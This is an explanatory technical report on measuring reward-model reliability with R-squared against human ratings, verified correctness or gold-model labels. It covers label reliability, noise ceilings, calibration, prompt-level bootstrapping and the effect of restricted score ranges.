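# R-squared between predicted and actual reward as a test of reward-model reliability

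## What R-squared measures when a reward model is tested

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers of large language models use these scores to choose among responses or to train another model, mainly because asking people to judge every response would cost too much. The score is a prediction of how good an independent judge would find the response, and it can be wrong.

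One way to measure how wrong a reward model is is to collect a set of responses and compare the score the model predicts for each with an actual score from an independent measure of quality. R-squared (R²) is the share of the variation in the actual scores that the predictions account for. It is a standard regression statistic that takes a few lines of code to compute, but it is harder to interpret because its value depends on which responses are in the set as well as on the reward model.

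### How a reward model learns to score

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small final layer to a pretrained language model, so that it outputs a single number for each pair of prompt and response. What the number means depends on the training data, and the most common data are comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) fitted a reward function to people's choices between short clips of an agent's behaviour, and developers of language models later adopted the method.

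The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a scale. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give each response a 0.5 probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that to 0.73, and a two-point lead raises it to 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen over rejected) over all pairs. Before averaging, a pair adds 0.13 to the total if the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 if the rejected response does, so confident mistakes add the most.

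Only the difference a − b enters the formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts, and the training data will not correct it. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. The scores also have no natural zero. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each reward model's scores so that responses from the starting model averaged zero before comparing the reward models.

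Developers can also train a reward model on separate ratings of each response, say from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, by minimising the squared difference between the model's score and the rating. For a group of responses to one prompt, *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) splits this loss into the error in the differences among the responses and the squared gap between the group's mean score and its mean rating. Training on ratings constrains both the differences and the mean, whereas training on comparisons constrains only the differences.

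For mathematics and code, developers also train outcome reward models on responses labeled correct or incorrect. An outcome reward model outputs the probability that an answer is correct, so its scale has a meaning from the start. About 80 percent of the responses it scores near 0.8 should be correct.

### Three uses

In best-of-n, a developer samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. All the comparisons are within one prompt, so the free constant doesn't affect which response is kept. Errors in the order of the lower-ranked responses don't affect it either. If the reward model swaps the ninth and tenth of sixteen responses, the developer still keeps the same one.

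In reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most versions subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from its starting point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) expresses the same idea as a constraint, maximising the predicted score while keeping KL divergence below a fixed limit. Best-of-n involves no training but also has a KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues compute as log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 0.6 for n = 4, about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, the largest n in their experiments.

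Of the uses of a reward model, filtering is the one standard tests cover least. A developer scores a large pool of responses to many different prompts and keeps the highest-scoring part, perhaps 30 percent, as training data for another model. The free constant matters a great deal in this case. If a reward model scored every response to a chemistry question two points too high, best-of-n would still pick the same chemistry answer, but a filter would keep mediocre chemistry answers and discard good answers on other subjects. More generally, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every choice within a prompt unchanged but can change which responses pass the filter.

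### What counts as the actual score

"Actual reward" sounds like a fixed thing, but researchers use the phrase, and others like it, for quite different measurements.

Human ratings are the most direct source of actual scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use HelpSteer, a public dataset whose validation set has four responses to each of 378 prompts. One annotator per response rated helpfulness from 0 to 4, so each score reflects that annotator's tastes and mistakes as well as the response's quality. Votes between two responses are easier to gather in bulk. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. A vote ranks two responses without scoring either, so votes must be converted into ratings before R² can be calculated.

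Correctness can serve as the actual score when a program can check the answer. Frick and colleagues also collected 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and labelled every response right or wrong by running unit tests on code or matching the final answer against a key. These labels are hard to dispute, but they cover only whether the response passed the check, so a lucky guess and a careful derivation both count as 1.

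A third option is to use a stronger model's judgments in place of human ones. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as their "gold" standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They chose this method because human labels would have cost too much. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4 to judge responses written by a version of Llama 2. The method is cheap and consistent, and researchers can score as many responses as they need. The drawback is that the gold model's judgments are treated as correct by definition. If it overrates long answers, a reward model that overrates them in the same way will look accurate.

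Some papers report an R² for predictions of the reward model's own later scores. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) wanted to choose which language model to send a prompt to before any model had answered it. They sampled 32 responses per prompt from each of five language models, averaged the scores that a reward model gave them, and trained a linear predictor to forecast that average from the prompt alone. With one of their reward models, R² on new prompts ranged from 0.46 to 0.59. These results are useful for choosing a model, but they don't show whether the reward model is right, since a reward model with a consistent error would be just as easy to forecast. Testing that requires actual scores from outside the reward model, such as human ratings, verified correctness or the verdicts of a separate gold model.

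### The definition of R-squared

Take N responses and number them i = 1 to N. Let sᵢ be the actual score of response i, pᵢ its predicted score, and s̄ the mean of all the actual scores. Then

R² = 1 − SSE / SST

SSE = Σ (sᵢ − pᵢ)²

SST = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)²

where Σ means the sum over all N responses. SSE, the sum of squared errors, measures how far the predictions miss. SST, the total sum of squares, measures how much the actual scores vary around their own mean. The reward model has no influence on SST, which depends entirely on the responses in the sample.

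An R² of 1 means that every prediction equals the actual score. An R² of 0 means that the predictions are no more accurate than giving every response the average actual score. R² is negative when they are less accurate than that, and it has no lower limit.

The squared correlation, r², is a close relative that people often report under the same name:

r² = [Σ (pᵢ − p̄)(sᵢ − s̄)]² / [Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)²]

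with p̄ for the mean predicted score. It measures how closely the points of a scatter plot lie to some straight line, whichever line fits best. R² measures how closely they lie to one particular line, on which predicted and actual scores are equal. The two agree once the best straight-line rescaling has been applied to the predictions.

An invented example shows how much R² and r² can differ. Four responses have actual scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the mean is 2.5 and SST is 5. The reward model predicts 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5. Each prediction is off by half a point, so SSE is 1 and R² is 0.8. Adding two points to every prediction leaves the ranking unchanged and r² still at 0.8, but SSE rises to 17 and R² falls to −2.4.

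An offset like this is an error for a reward model trained to reproduce ratings on a 0 to 4 scale, but not for one trained on comparisons, because comparisons don't fix the zero point. Which figure to report depends on how the model was trained and on its intended use. Squaring the correlation also removes its sign. A reward model that ranked responses exactly backwards could have an r² of 1, so the plain correlation r belongs beside it.

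### Where the test stands in current practice

Most published results on reward models are ranking accuracies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes accuracy as the main way of evaluating reward models and defines it for each prompt as the share of response pairs that the reward model orders the same way as the ground truth. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), one of the current standard benchmarks, builds on the same idea. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. The sixth domain has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and the size of the gaps between scores also counts there.

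Frick and colleagues report a different kind of correlation, between each reward model's ranking of 20 language models and the ranking from human votes. A reward model could do well on this test and still score single responses very inaccurately, because overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel in the averages.

Correlation between individual scores and human judgments is more common in research on evaluation metrics, the programs that grade translations and summaries. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that the two fields do much the same job but rarely cite each other, with less than a tenth of citations going from one to the other. In one of his experiments, several language models judged whether a summary was faithful to its source article. Their verdicts matched the human ones 70 to 74 percent of the time, but the correlations were only 0.42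 to 0.50, which gives an r² of 0.18 to 0.25. R² can therefore be much lower than the accuracies readers are used to seeing on benchmarks, even when both describe the same judgments.

No single paper seems to have introduced R² as a test of reward models. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) plotted learned reward against the true game score and noted that a perfectly aligned reward model would put every point on a straight line. An early use of R² by name came later, in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (2024), where Zhang, Shen and colleagues wanted to identify responses with scores reliable enough to train on. Their actual score was verified correctness on programming problems. They grouped responses with similar predicted scores, averaged the actual scores in each group, fitted a straight line and reported an R² of 0.886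 for a model's unfiltered responses. This figure is a squared correlation because they fitted the line first, and it leaves out most of the error on single responses because each point is a group average. Zhang and colleagues call R² "not a perfect tool" for choosing what to filter.

A figure like 0.886 also depends on the sample used to calculate it. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) reports other statistics on three reward models and warns that each describes one reward model, one target, one set of candidate responses and one context, and doesn't measure a reward model's intrinsic quality. The same is true of R². A developer running best-of-16 will act only on the highest score in each batch, and a long reinforcement learning run will end up scoring responses that the starting model almost never wrote. In either case, the developer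 needs to know whether the scores that will arise in that use can be trusted for it.

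## Collecting the scores and computing the overall figure

### Choosing the responses

The responses in the test should come from the reference policy, the model whose responses the reward model will judge. The developer samples them with the prompts, temperature and length limit planned for later use. Responses from a public dataset are easier to get, but they contain the mistakes of the other models that wrote them.

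The sample should also keep the reference policy's natural distribution of quality. If one in fifty of its responses is hopeless, the same should be true of the test. Adding weak responses from a poorer model increases the variation in actual scores, which usually raises R² even though the reward model hasn't changed. Deliberately sampling extremes strengthens this effect. *CogEvol* (2026), which trained models to generate learning pages, compared its reward with human ratings of 128 pages. For each of eight prompts, a small model and a large model each generated eight pages. Some of the agreement on a sample like this comes from telling the two models' pages apart, which is easier than ranking pages from the same model.

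Leaving out awkward cases also distorts the sample. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's comparison of nine scorers, choosing the scorer by the quality of the responses it selected gained 0.040 rating points over choosing it by within-prompt accuracy. The gain disappeared when they dropped 57 prompts whose four responses had all received the same rating. Such prompts belong in the R² calculation, even if they look useless for testing ranking, because the reward model still has to predict the rating their responses share.

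The reward model should receive each response in the same form as it will in actual use. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cut conversations down to the last user message, the score of the final response changed by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations in all seventeen models they tried.

With a fixed budget for labels, adding prompts usually gives more information than adding responses per prompt, because responses to the same prompt partly repeat the same information. As a rough guide, N responses with m per prompt give as much information about an average as N / (1 + (m − 1)c) responses to separate prompts, where c is the share of the variation that lies between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate c at 0.26 for the human ratings in HelpSteer's validation set, so its 1,512 responses are equivalent to about 850 responses to separate prompts. The test still needs at least two responses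 per prompt, and preferably four or more, to show whether the reward model can distinguish between responses to the same prompt.

### Holding out whole prompts

The test should use prompts that played no part in training the reward model or in fitting or choosing anything else. Splitting the data by response isn't enough. Two answers to one question share its subject, its difficulty and often its correct solution, so a reward model trained on one has an advantage in scoring the other. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* splits by item, with 30 percent for calibration and 70 percent for evaluation, and acknowledges that the two parts may share prompts. Its results therefore apply to new responses but may not extend to new prompts.

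A careless split can leave duplicate prompts within the validation set and between it and the training set. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the 519 validation prompts of HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, had only 511 distinct opening messages, or 509 ignoring capitalization and spacing. They also removed 99 training pairs whose opening message also opened a validation conversation. A search for exact matches would still miss a reworded question.

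Testers often can't find out which prompts someone else's reward model was trained on. Most of the released models in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's study have no clear statement on whether HelpSteer2 was in their training data. Newly written prompts are the safest choice, and Malik and colleagues used them for RewardBench 2 instead of reusing prompts from existing evaluations.

*CogEvol* used agreement with human ratings to choose among instructions for its AI judge during development. This is a sensible use of the ratings, but if a developer tries ten versions on one set of ratings and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck. The final R² should therefore come from prompts that were not used to choose the version.

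### Estimating the reliability of the labels

Human ratings contain error, and a reward model can't predict error that is random. To find out how much of the variation is random, write each actual score as

s = t + e

where t is the average rating the response would get from an unlimited number of raters, and e is the error in the ratings it did get. The reliability of the scores, ρ, is the share of their variance that comes from t:

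ρ = Var(t) / Var(s)

If a second, similar group of people rated the same responses, the correlation between the two sets of scores would also be about ρ. Estimating ρ therefore requires at least two ratings per response for at least part of the sample.

The split-half method divides each response's raters at random into two groups, averages the ratings in each group and correlates the averages across responses. This gives the reliability of half the raters. The Spearman-Brown formula converts it to the full number, and more generally gives the reliability of an average of k ratings when one rating has reliability ρ₁:

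ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

With ρ₁ = 0.5, three ratings give 0.75 and nine give 0.9, so the first two extra ratings add 0.25 and the next six add 0.15 in total.

Another method is the intraclass correlation, which compares how much ratings differ between items with how much they differ within each item. It assumes the same number of ratings for each item. *SCRIBE* (2026), a paper on brain-based representations of meaning, had 8 to 20 ratings per item, so it repeatedly drew eight per item at random and averaged the results. The reliability of the eight-rating mean was 0.72 to 0.84. As a check, it shuffled the ratings across items, and at least 95 percent of the shuffles gave a value below 0.13.

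When the number of ratings per item varies a lot, it is better to use a method that allows for this. In *Rho-Perfect*, Cumlin (2026) estimates Var(e) by dividing the variance of each item's ratings by the number of ratings, then averaging over all items. Subtracting this from the variance of the mean ratings gives Var(t). Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. On a set of movies with between 5 and 583 ratings each, two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.73. Cumlin's method estimated 0.72 from one half alone, while an intraclass correlation gave 0.90.

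The choice of method can matter as much with ratings of language models. For HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the reliability of a single rater at 0.48, 0.62 or 0.78, depending on how they calculated it. HelpSteer2 collected three to five ratings for each response and kept the three that agreed most. The 0.78 comes from those three ratings, whose agreement overstates how well raters agree in general. The original HelpSteer has only one rating per response, so its reliability can't be estimated from the dataset itself, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used figures from HelpSteer2 instead.

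### The noise ceiling

Reliability sets the highest R² any predictor can reach. If the label error e averages zero and is independent of the predicted score p, the average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (s − p)² = average of (t − p)² + Var(e)

Dividing both sides by Var(s) and subtracting from 1 gives

R² = ρ − average of (t − p)² / Var(s)

The subtracted term can't be negative, so R² can't exceed ρ. It equals ρ only if the reward model predicts t exactly for every response. A reward model tested against single ratings with a reliability of 0.5 can reach 0.5 at most, and against the average of three such ratings it can reach 0.75. (In a finite sample, luck can push the figure slightly over.)

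Papers often report the ceiling for the correlation instead, as *SCRIBE* and Cumlin do. That ceiling is the square root of ρ, so a reliability of 0.5 gives a ceiling of 0.71. Comparing an R² with that number would make a good reward model look mediocre.

Dividing the observed figure by the labels' reliability gives an estimate of the figure against error-free labels. For example, an observed r² of 0.40 against a single rating with reliability 0.5 becomes 0.80. The same division works for R², as rearranging the last equation shows. The developer can check the estimate by collecting two more ratings on part of the sample. The average of three ratings has a reliability of 0.75, so the reward model's r² against that average should be about 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

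Correcting for label noise doesn't always turn a low figure into a high one. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) predicted how safe people would find a street from a picture of it. The reliability of a single rating was only 0.138, and with a mean of 7.4 ratings per image, the ceiling on the correlation was 0.737. The observed correlation was 0.262, and the correction raised it to 0.355. Noisy labels had therefore reduced r² from about 0.13 to 0.07, so even perfect labels would have left most of the variation unexplained.

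Random variation in the predictions also lowers the observed figure. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) allows for this by multiplying the reliability of the human ratings by the reliability of the model before taking the square root. A reward model that outputs one number usually needs little adjustment. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reworded prompts three times and scored the responses again, seven reward models had reliabilities of 0.95 to 0.99. A language model that samples a rating from 1 to 5 varies more between runs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested two models this way and averaged ten samples per response.

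### When the correction misleads

Uncertainty in the reliability estimate carries over to the corrected figure. Suppose a reward model has an r² of 0.40 against single HelpSteer2 ratings. Dividing by the three reliability estimates of 0.48, 0.62 and 0.78 gives 0.83, 0.65 and 0.51. A report should always give the uncorrected figure beside the corrected one, along with the reliability and how it was estimated.

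Shared bias is a more serious problem, because more ratings don't reduce it. Suppose raters favour long answers, and the reward model learned the same preference from similar raters. The actual score is then

s = q + b + e

with q for real quality, b for the bonus for length and e for random error. Let their variances be 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and let the three be independent of one another. Raters agree about b as much as they agree about q, so the reliability is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A reward model that predicts q + b exactly has an observed R² of 0.75 and a corrected R² of 1. Its squared correlation with real quality is 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. If the developer hires a hundred raters per response, the reliability approaches 1 and the 0.67 stays where it is.

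Labels from another AI model make shared bias more likely. Two of the language models Gehrmann used to judge summaries agreed 89 percent of the time, while human raters agreed 73 percent. He takes this as a sign that the models rely on similar features. A gold model that always gives the same response the same label has a measured reliability of 1, so correcting for unreliability changes nothing and the bias remains. The only way to detect it is to compare some of the scores with a different kind of label, such as ratings from experts who have time to check the facts.

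Verified correctness has a related weakness. A unit test that gives the same result on every run has no random error, so the ceiling on R-squared is 1, but the test may still reject a valid solution every time.

A reward model trained on the same ratings used to test it may have learned their random errors, which could push its score above the ceiling. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) treats a score above the ceiling as a sign of leaked labels, an underestimated ceiling or a mismatch between how the score and the ceiling were calculated. It also divides the annotators into two groups, estimates the ceiling from one and tests the model on the other, so that the same random errors can't affect both.

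A noise ceiling can be much higher than the score a single human rater would get, so a reward model can be well below its ceiling and still be more accurate than one person. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) compared an automated scorer of spoken fluency with the consensus of 80 raters. The consensus was so reliable that a perfect scorer could have correlated with it at 0.99, but a single trained rater reached only about 0.62.

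Reliability also varies between parts of the data. Cumlin tested a model that predicts the quality of speech recordings and found a correlation of 0.87 overall, with a ceiling of 0.95. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.39 and the ceiling to 0.70. The squared ceiling is 0.49 for that subset, compared with 0.91 for the whole set. Using the overall ceiling for the subset would have attributed some of the raters' disagreement to the model. The model still did much worse on those recordings when measured against their own ceiling.

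### Choosing the formula

Tarald Kvålseth's *Cautionary Note about R²* (1985) compared eight formulas used for R² and proposed a ninth. *Pitfalls of R2*, the guide to the kvr2 software package, which computes all nine, explains that the standard formulas agree for an ordinary straight-line regression with an intercept but can differ widely in other cases. Kvålseth recommended the definition used here.

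One example in kvr2's guide has ten points that slope downwards, but the line fitted to them is forced through the origin and slopes upwards. Kvålseth's preferred formula for R-squared gives −8.2, while the squared correlation, which ignores the direction of the relationship, gives 0.90.

A reward model under test is in a similar position, since nobody has fitted it to the test data. Take five responses with actual scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and two sets of predictions:

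| Predicted scores | Squared error (SSE) | r² | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 20 | 1 | −1 |
| 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2, 3.4 | 6.4 | 1 | 0.36 |

In both cases, the actual rewards run from 1 to 5 and their total variation is 10. Both sets of predictions rank the responses perfectly and fall on a straight line when plotted against the actual rewards. The predictions of 3 to 7 are all two points too high, and always guessing 3 would have been more accurate. The predictions of 2.6 to 3.4 have the right average but only a fifth of the spread.

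The difference between the two statistics follows from a short formula. Let σₛ and σₚ be the standard deviations of the actual and predicted scores, and r the correlation. Then

R² = r² − (σₚ/σₛ − r)² − ((p̄ − s̄)/σₛ)²

The middle term is how much R-squared falls when the predictions have the wrong spread, and the last term is how much it falls when they have the wrong average. The wrong spread lowers R-squared by 0.64 for predictions of 2.6 to 3.4, and the wrong average lowers it by 2 for predictions of 3 to 7.

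Both errors are common. In *CogEvol*, the reward averaged 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human scores averaged 0.25. Scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.25 can't have a variance above 0.1875, so the difference in means alone would limit R² to at most 0.55, even with a perfect ranking. If the human scores had a more realistic standard deviation of 0.25, R² would be at most −0.35.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied scores that bunch together in *RewardVerse* by asking AI models to rate 240 videos from 1 to 5 and comparing the results with human labels. The scores from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had a standard deviation of only 0.26. Giving it written criteria raised this to 0.47. Gemini-3.1-Pro's scores were too spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Written criteria lowered this to about 1.16, closer to the spread of the human ratings.

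But the best spread for prediction is smaller than the spread of the actual scores. The middle term in the formula is zero when σₚ/σₛ equals r, so a reward model with a correlation of 0.5 should spread its scores half as widely as the raters do. If it spreads them equally widely, R² is 0 even when the average is right. Some bunching towards the middle is therefore appropriate when a reward model is often wrong.

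The choice of statistic can change which model comes out best. *Generalizability of polygenic prediction models* (Staerk, Klinkhammer and colleagues, 2024) tested three methods of predicting traits from genes. For body mass index in people of European ancestry, BayesR had the highest squared correlation, at 0.099, and PRScs had the lowest, at 0.055. When the methods were scored by the proportion by which they reduced squared prediction error relative to a constant guess, PRScs came first with 0.048 and BayesR second with 0.036.

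Staerk and colleagues also point out that the constant guess can be the average of the training data or of the test data, and they recommend stating the definition beside every R². This report uses the test average, which is easy to compute for any reward model but less stable in a small test.

### Putting the scores on the scale of the labels

R² can be computed directly from the scores of a reward model trained on ratings, but the scores of one trained on comparisons aren't in rating points, and both their zero and their unit are arbitrary. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits Bradley-Terry ratings on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Converting ordinary Bradley-Terry scores to this scale multiplies them by about 174, which leaves every predicted choice unchanged but would make an R² against ratings from 1 to 5 useless. The paper also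 warns that equal proxy and gold ratings on a plot don't mean that the two judges have the same preferences.

Before computing R², the tester therefore needs a mapping from reward-model scores to the scale of the labels. The simplest is a straight line,

mapped score = α + β × raw score

with α and β chosen to minimise squared error on a set of calibration prompts. For the bunched predictions in the table, α = −12 and β = 5 would restore 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 exactly. If the labels are correct or incorrect, a logistic curve that outputs a probability is the usual choice.

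The calibration prompts must be separate from the test prompts. If the tester fits the line to the test data, R² automatically equals r², and the test can't reveal a wrong average or spread. If the line is fitted on other data, R² will be at or below r², and the gap shows how badly the line transferred. Staerk and colleagues rescaled their genetic scores with a regression on training and validation data before testing them on other people.

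A straight line may be too simple if, for example, the raw score keeps rising after the ratings have levelled off. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* tried averages within bins, a smooth curve, and isotonic regression, which can fit any shape that never falls. It chose the number of bins and the smoothness by cross-validation within the calibration data. Flexible curves need more labels, so a straight line is a good starting point with a few hundred responses. No single curve can remove offsets that differ from prompt to prompt.

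A developer doesn't need the mapping for uses that depend only on the order of the scores, such as best-of-n or keeping the top 30 percent of a pool. Scores that are uniformly too high or too close together still select the same responses. For these uses, r² is a fairer summary than R², although it measures fit to a straight line and so can be below 1 even when the order is perfect.

A fixed threshold, such as keeping every response above 4, depends on the average and spread of the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that sending questions to different models and blocking unsafe output both need a calibration step on top of Bradley-Terry scores for this reason. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that a threshold set on one dataset can keep a very different share of responses on another. They set raw-score thresholds that kept 30 percent of the responses in one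 half of HelpSteer. The same thresholds kept 26 to 35 percent in the other half, but on HelpSteer2 they kept 46 to 60 percent for five of the six reward models.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in reinforcement learning, though it can change which responses pass a fixed threshold. The scale of the rewards does matter, unlike in ranking, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. A developer who swaps one reward model for another with the same r² and twice the spread will therefore be training with a weaker effective KL penalty, unless the algorithm rescales the rewards.

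### Bootstrapping over prompts

An R² from a few hundred prompts is an estimate, and testers usually put an interval around it with the bootstrap, which recomputes the figure on many random resamples of the data. For reward models, the tester resamples prompts, keeping all the responses to each one. From a test of 500 prompts, the tester draws 500 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then recomputes R², including the average actual score, and repeats the process perhaps 2,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of the results.

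Resampling single responses would treat them as independent, which would usually make the interval too narrow. With 1,000 responses, ten to each of 100 prompts, and an r² of 0.40, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.35 to 0.45 if the responses were independent and their scores roughly normally distributed. If all ten responses to each prompt had identical scores, there would be effectively only 100 observations, and the interval would run from about 0.25 to 0.55. Real data lie between these cases, and resampling prompts accounts for the dependence without a separate estimate of it.

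Grouping comparisons by prompt requires a record of which response belongs to which prompt. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* resampled the wins and losses in its stored comparisons 200 times. It notes that comparisons sharing a prompt can be dependent, but its saved table no longer had the identifiers needed to group them. Keeping a prompt identifier and a rater identifier in every row takes almost no effort or storage.

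To compare two reward models, the tester should compute both R-squared values on the same resampled prompts and calculate a confidence interval for the difference. Hard prompts tend to lower both values, so the difference is often much more certain than either value. If the tester also picks the best of several models, they should repeat that selection in each resample.

The interval also depends on whether the mapping is kept fixed or refitted. Keeping α and β fixed gives an interval for that particular mapping, which is the right interval if the developer will deploy the mapping unchanged. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski do this in several analyses and describe the intervals as conditional on the fitted transformation. Refitting the mapping on resampled calibration prompts each time also includes the uncertainty from calibration in the interval.

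### Checking for outlying points

Both statistics square distances, so a few extreme responses can largely determine the result. Suppose 99 responses have uncorrelated actual and predicted scores, both with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For these, r² is 0 and R² is −1. Adding one response with an actual score of 10 and a predicted score of 10 raises r² to 0.25 and R² to 0.

Ratings from 1 to 5 can't produce a point quite that extreme, but if nearly every response earns a 4 and a few broken ones earn a 1, the broken ones still account for most of the variation. Responses cut off at the length limit are a likely source. Of the 3,246 responses Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated for a test of instruction-following, 172 reached the limit. Predicted scores often have no upper or lower bound, so one absurd prediction can also pull R² far below zero even when the rest are accurate.

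A scatter plot will usually show the problem. To measure it, the tester can leave out one prompt at a time, recompute R² and list the prompts that change it most, then leave out the top five or ten together. Kvålseth's ninth formula gives another check by replacing sums of squares with medians:

1 − (median of |s − p| / median of |s − s̄|)²

For the bunched predictions in the table, this gives 0.36, the same as R², because no single point dominates. A large gap between the two values is a reason to look at individual responses.

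The developer should report R² both with and without outlying responses. If the reference policy produces broken responses as often as they appear in the sample, the reward model needs to recognise them, and the headline figure should include them. If R² falls from 0.6 to 0.1 when ten of 500 prompts are removed, the reward model may be good at spotting broken responses, but the developer has little evidence that it can tell a good response from an average one.

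## Computing R-squared by score range

If the reward model's errors are the same size everywhere, R² is higher in samples where the actual rewards vary more. The effect of broken responses on R² is an extreme case of this.

When testers divide the data into score bands, such as the top tenth by predicted score, and compute R² in each, the values for narrow bands are usually far below the overall R². Part of the drop comes from the narrow range and would affect any reward model, so the tester has to work out how large that part is before concluding that the reward model fails among good responses.

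### How a narrower range lowers R-squared

Suppose the actual score follows a straight line in the predicted score, plus error:

s = α + βp + e

The error e averages zero at every predicted score and always has the same standard deviation, σ. If V is the variance of the predicted scores in the whole sample, the line contributes β²V to the variance of the actual scores and the error contributes σ². The squared correlation is the line's share:

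r² = β²V / (β²V + σ²)

Now keep only the responses whose predicted scores fall in a certain band. Let u² be the variance of the predicted scores in the band divided by V. Selecting by predicted score changes neither the line nor the errors around it, so

r²(band) = β²u²V / (β²u²V + σ²)

As shares of the overall variance in actual scores, β²V is r² and σ² is 1 − r². Substituting them gives

r²(band) = r²u² / (1 − r² + r²u²)

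Restricting the data to the band multiplies the ratio of explained to unexplained variance by u². With an overall r² of 0.64, that ratio is 0.64 / 0.36, or 1.78. In a band where the predictions have half their overall variance, the ratio is 0.89, which corresponds to an r² of 0.47.

The formula assumes that the relation between predicted and actual reward is a straight line over the whole range, that the residual spread is the same at every predicted score, and that the tester selected the band by predicted score. It doesn't require the scores to be normally distributed. The tester can calculate u² from the predicted scores alone, before anyone labels a response.

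The formula gives the squared correlation, which equals R² within a band if the reward model is calibrated, meaning that the responses it scores at 4 have an average actual score of 4, and likewise for every other score. Calibration errors lower R² more in a narrow band because actual scores vary less there. If every prediction is too high by 0.3 standard deviations of the actual score, overall R² falls from 0.64 to 0.55, while R² in the top tenth of a normal distribution falls from 0.23 to 0.04.

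R² in a band should also use the band's own average actual score as its baseline. Some software uses the average of the whole test instead, which credits the reward model in the top band for predicting that these responses are better than average. With the whole-test baseline, the top-tenth figure would be 0.85 instead of 0.23.

### A worked example

In this example, scores are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations of the actual score. A calibrated reward model with an overall r² of 0.64 then has a predicted-score variance of 0.64 and a residual standard deviation of 0.6, the square root of 0.36. A weaker model with an r² of 0.25 has a residual standard deviation of 0.87.

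For a normal distribution, u² follows from the cutoff. If a band contains the top fraction q of responses, z is its cutoff in standard deviations and h is the height of the normal curve at z, then

u² = 1 + zh/q − (h/q)²

For the top tenth, z is 1.282 and h is 0.1755, so u² is 0.17. If the sample pools the top and bottom tenths, the last term is zero and u² is 3.25.

| Sample | u² | r², stronger model | r², weaker model |
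|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 1 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Top and bottom tenths pooled | 3.25 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Middle 80 percent | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Top tenth alone | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

In every row, the residual spread is 0.6 for the stronger model and 0.87 for the weaker one. A developer who saw only the r² values could easily choose the wrong model, because the weaker model tested on extremes (0.52) looks better than the stronger model tested on middling responses (0.44).

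The stronger model's overall R-squared of 0.64 is also higher than its R-squared within the top tenth, the middle or the bottom tenth. About 39 percent of the variation in actual scores lies between these three groups, and only the overall R-squared reflects how well the reward model tells them apart.

Bands with equal numbers of responses can differ greatly in width. In this example, the tenth of responses just above the median covers such a small range of predicted scores that r² there is about 0.01. In the top tenth, r² is 0.23, although the reward model is equally accurate in both bands.

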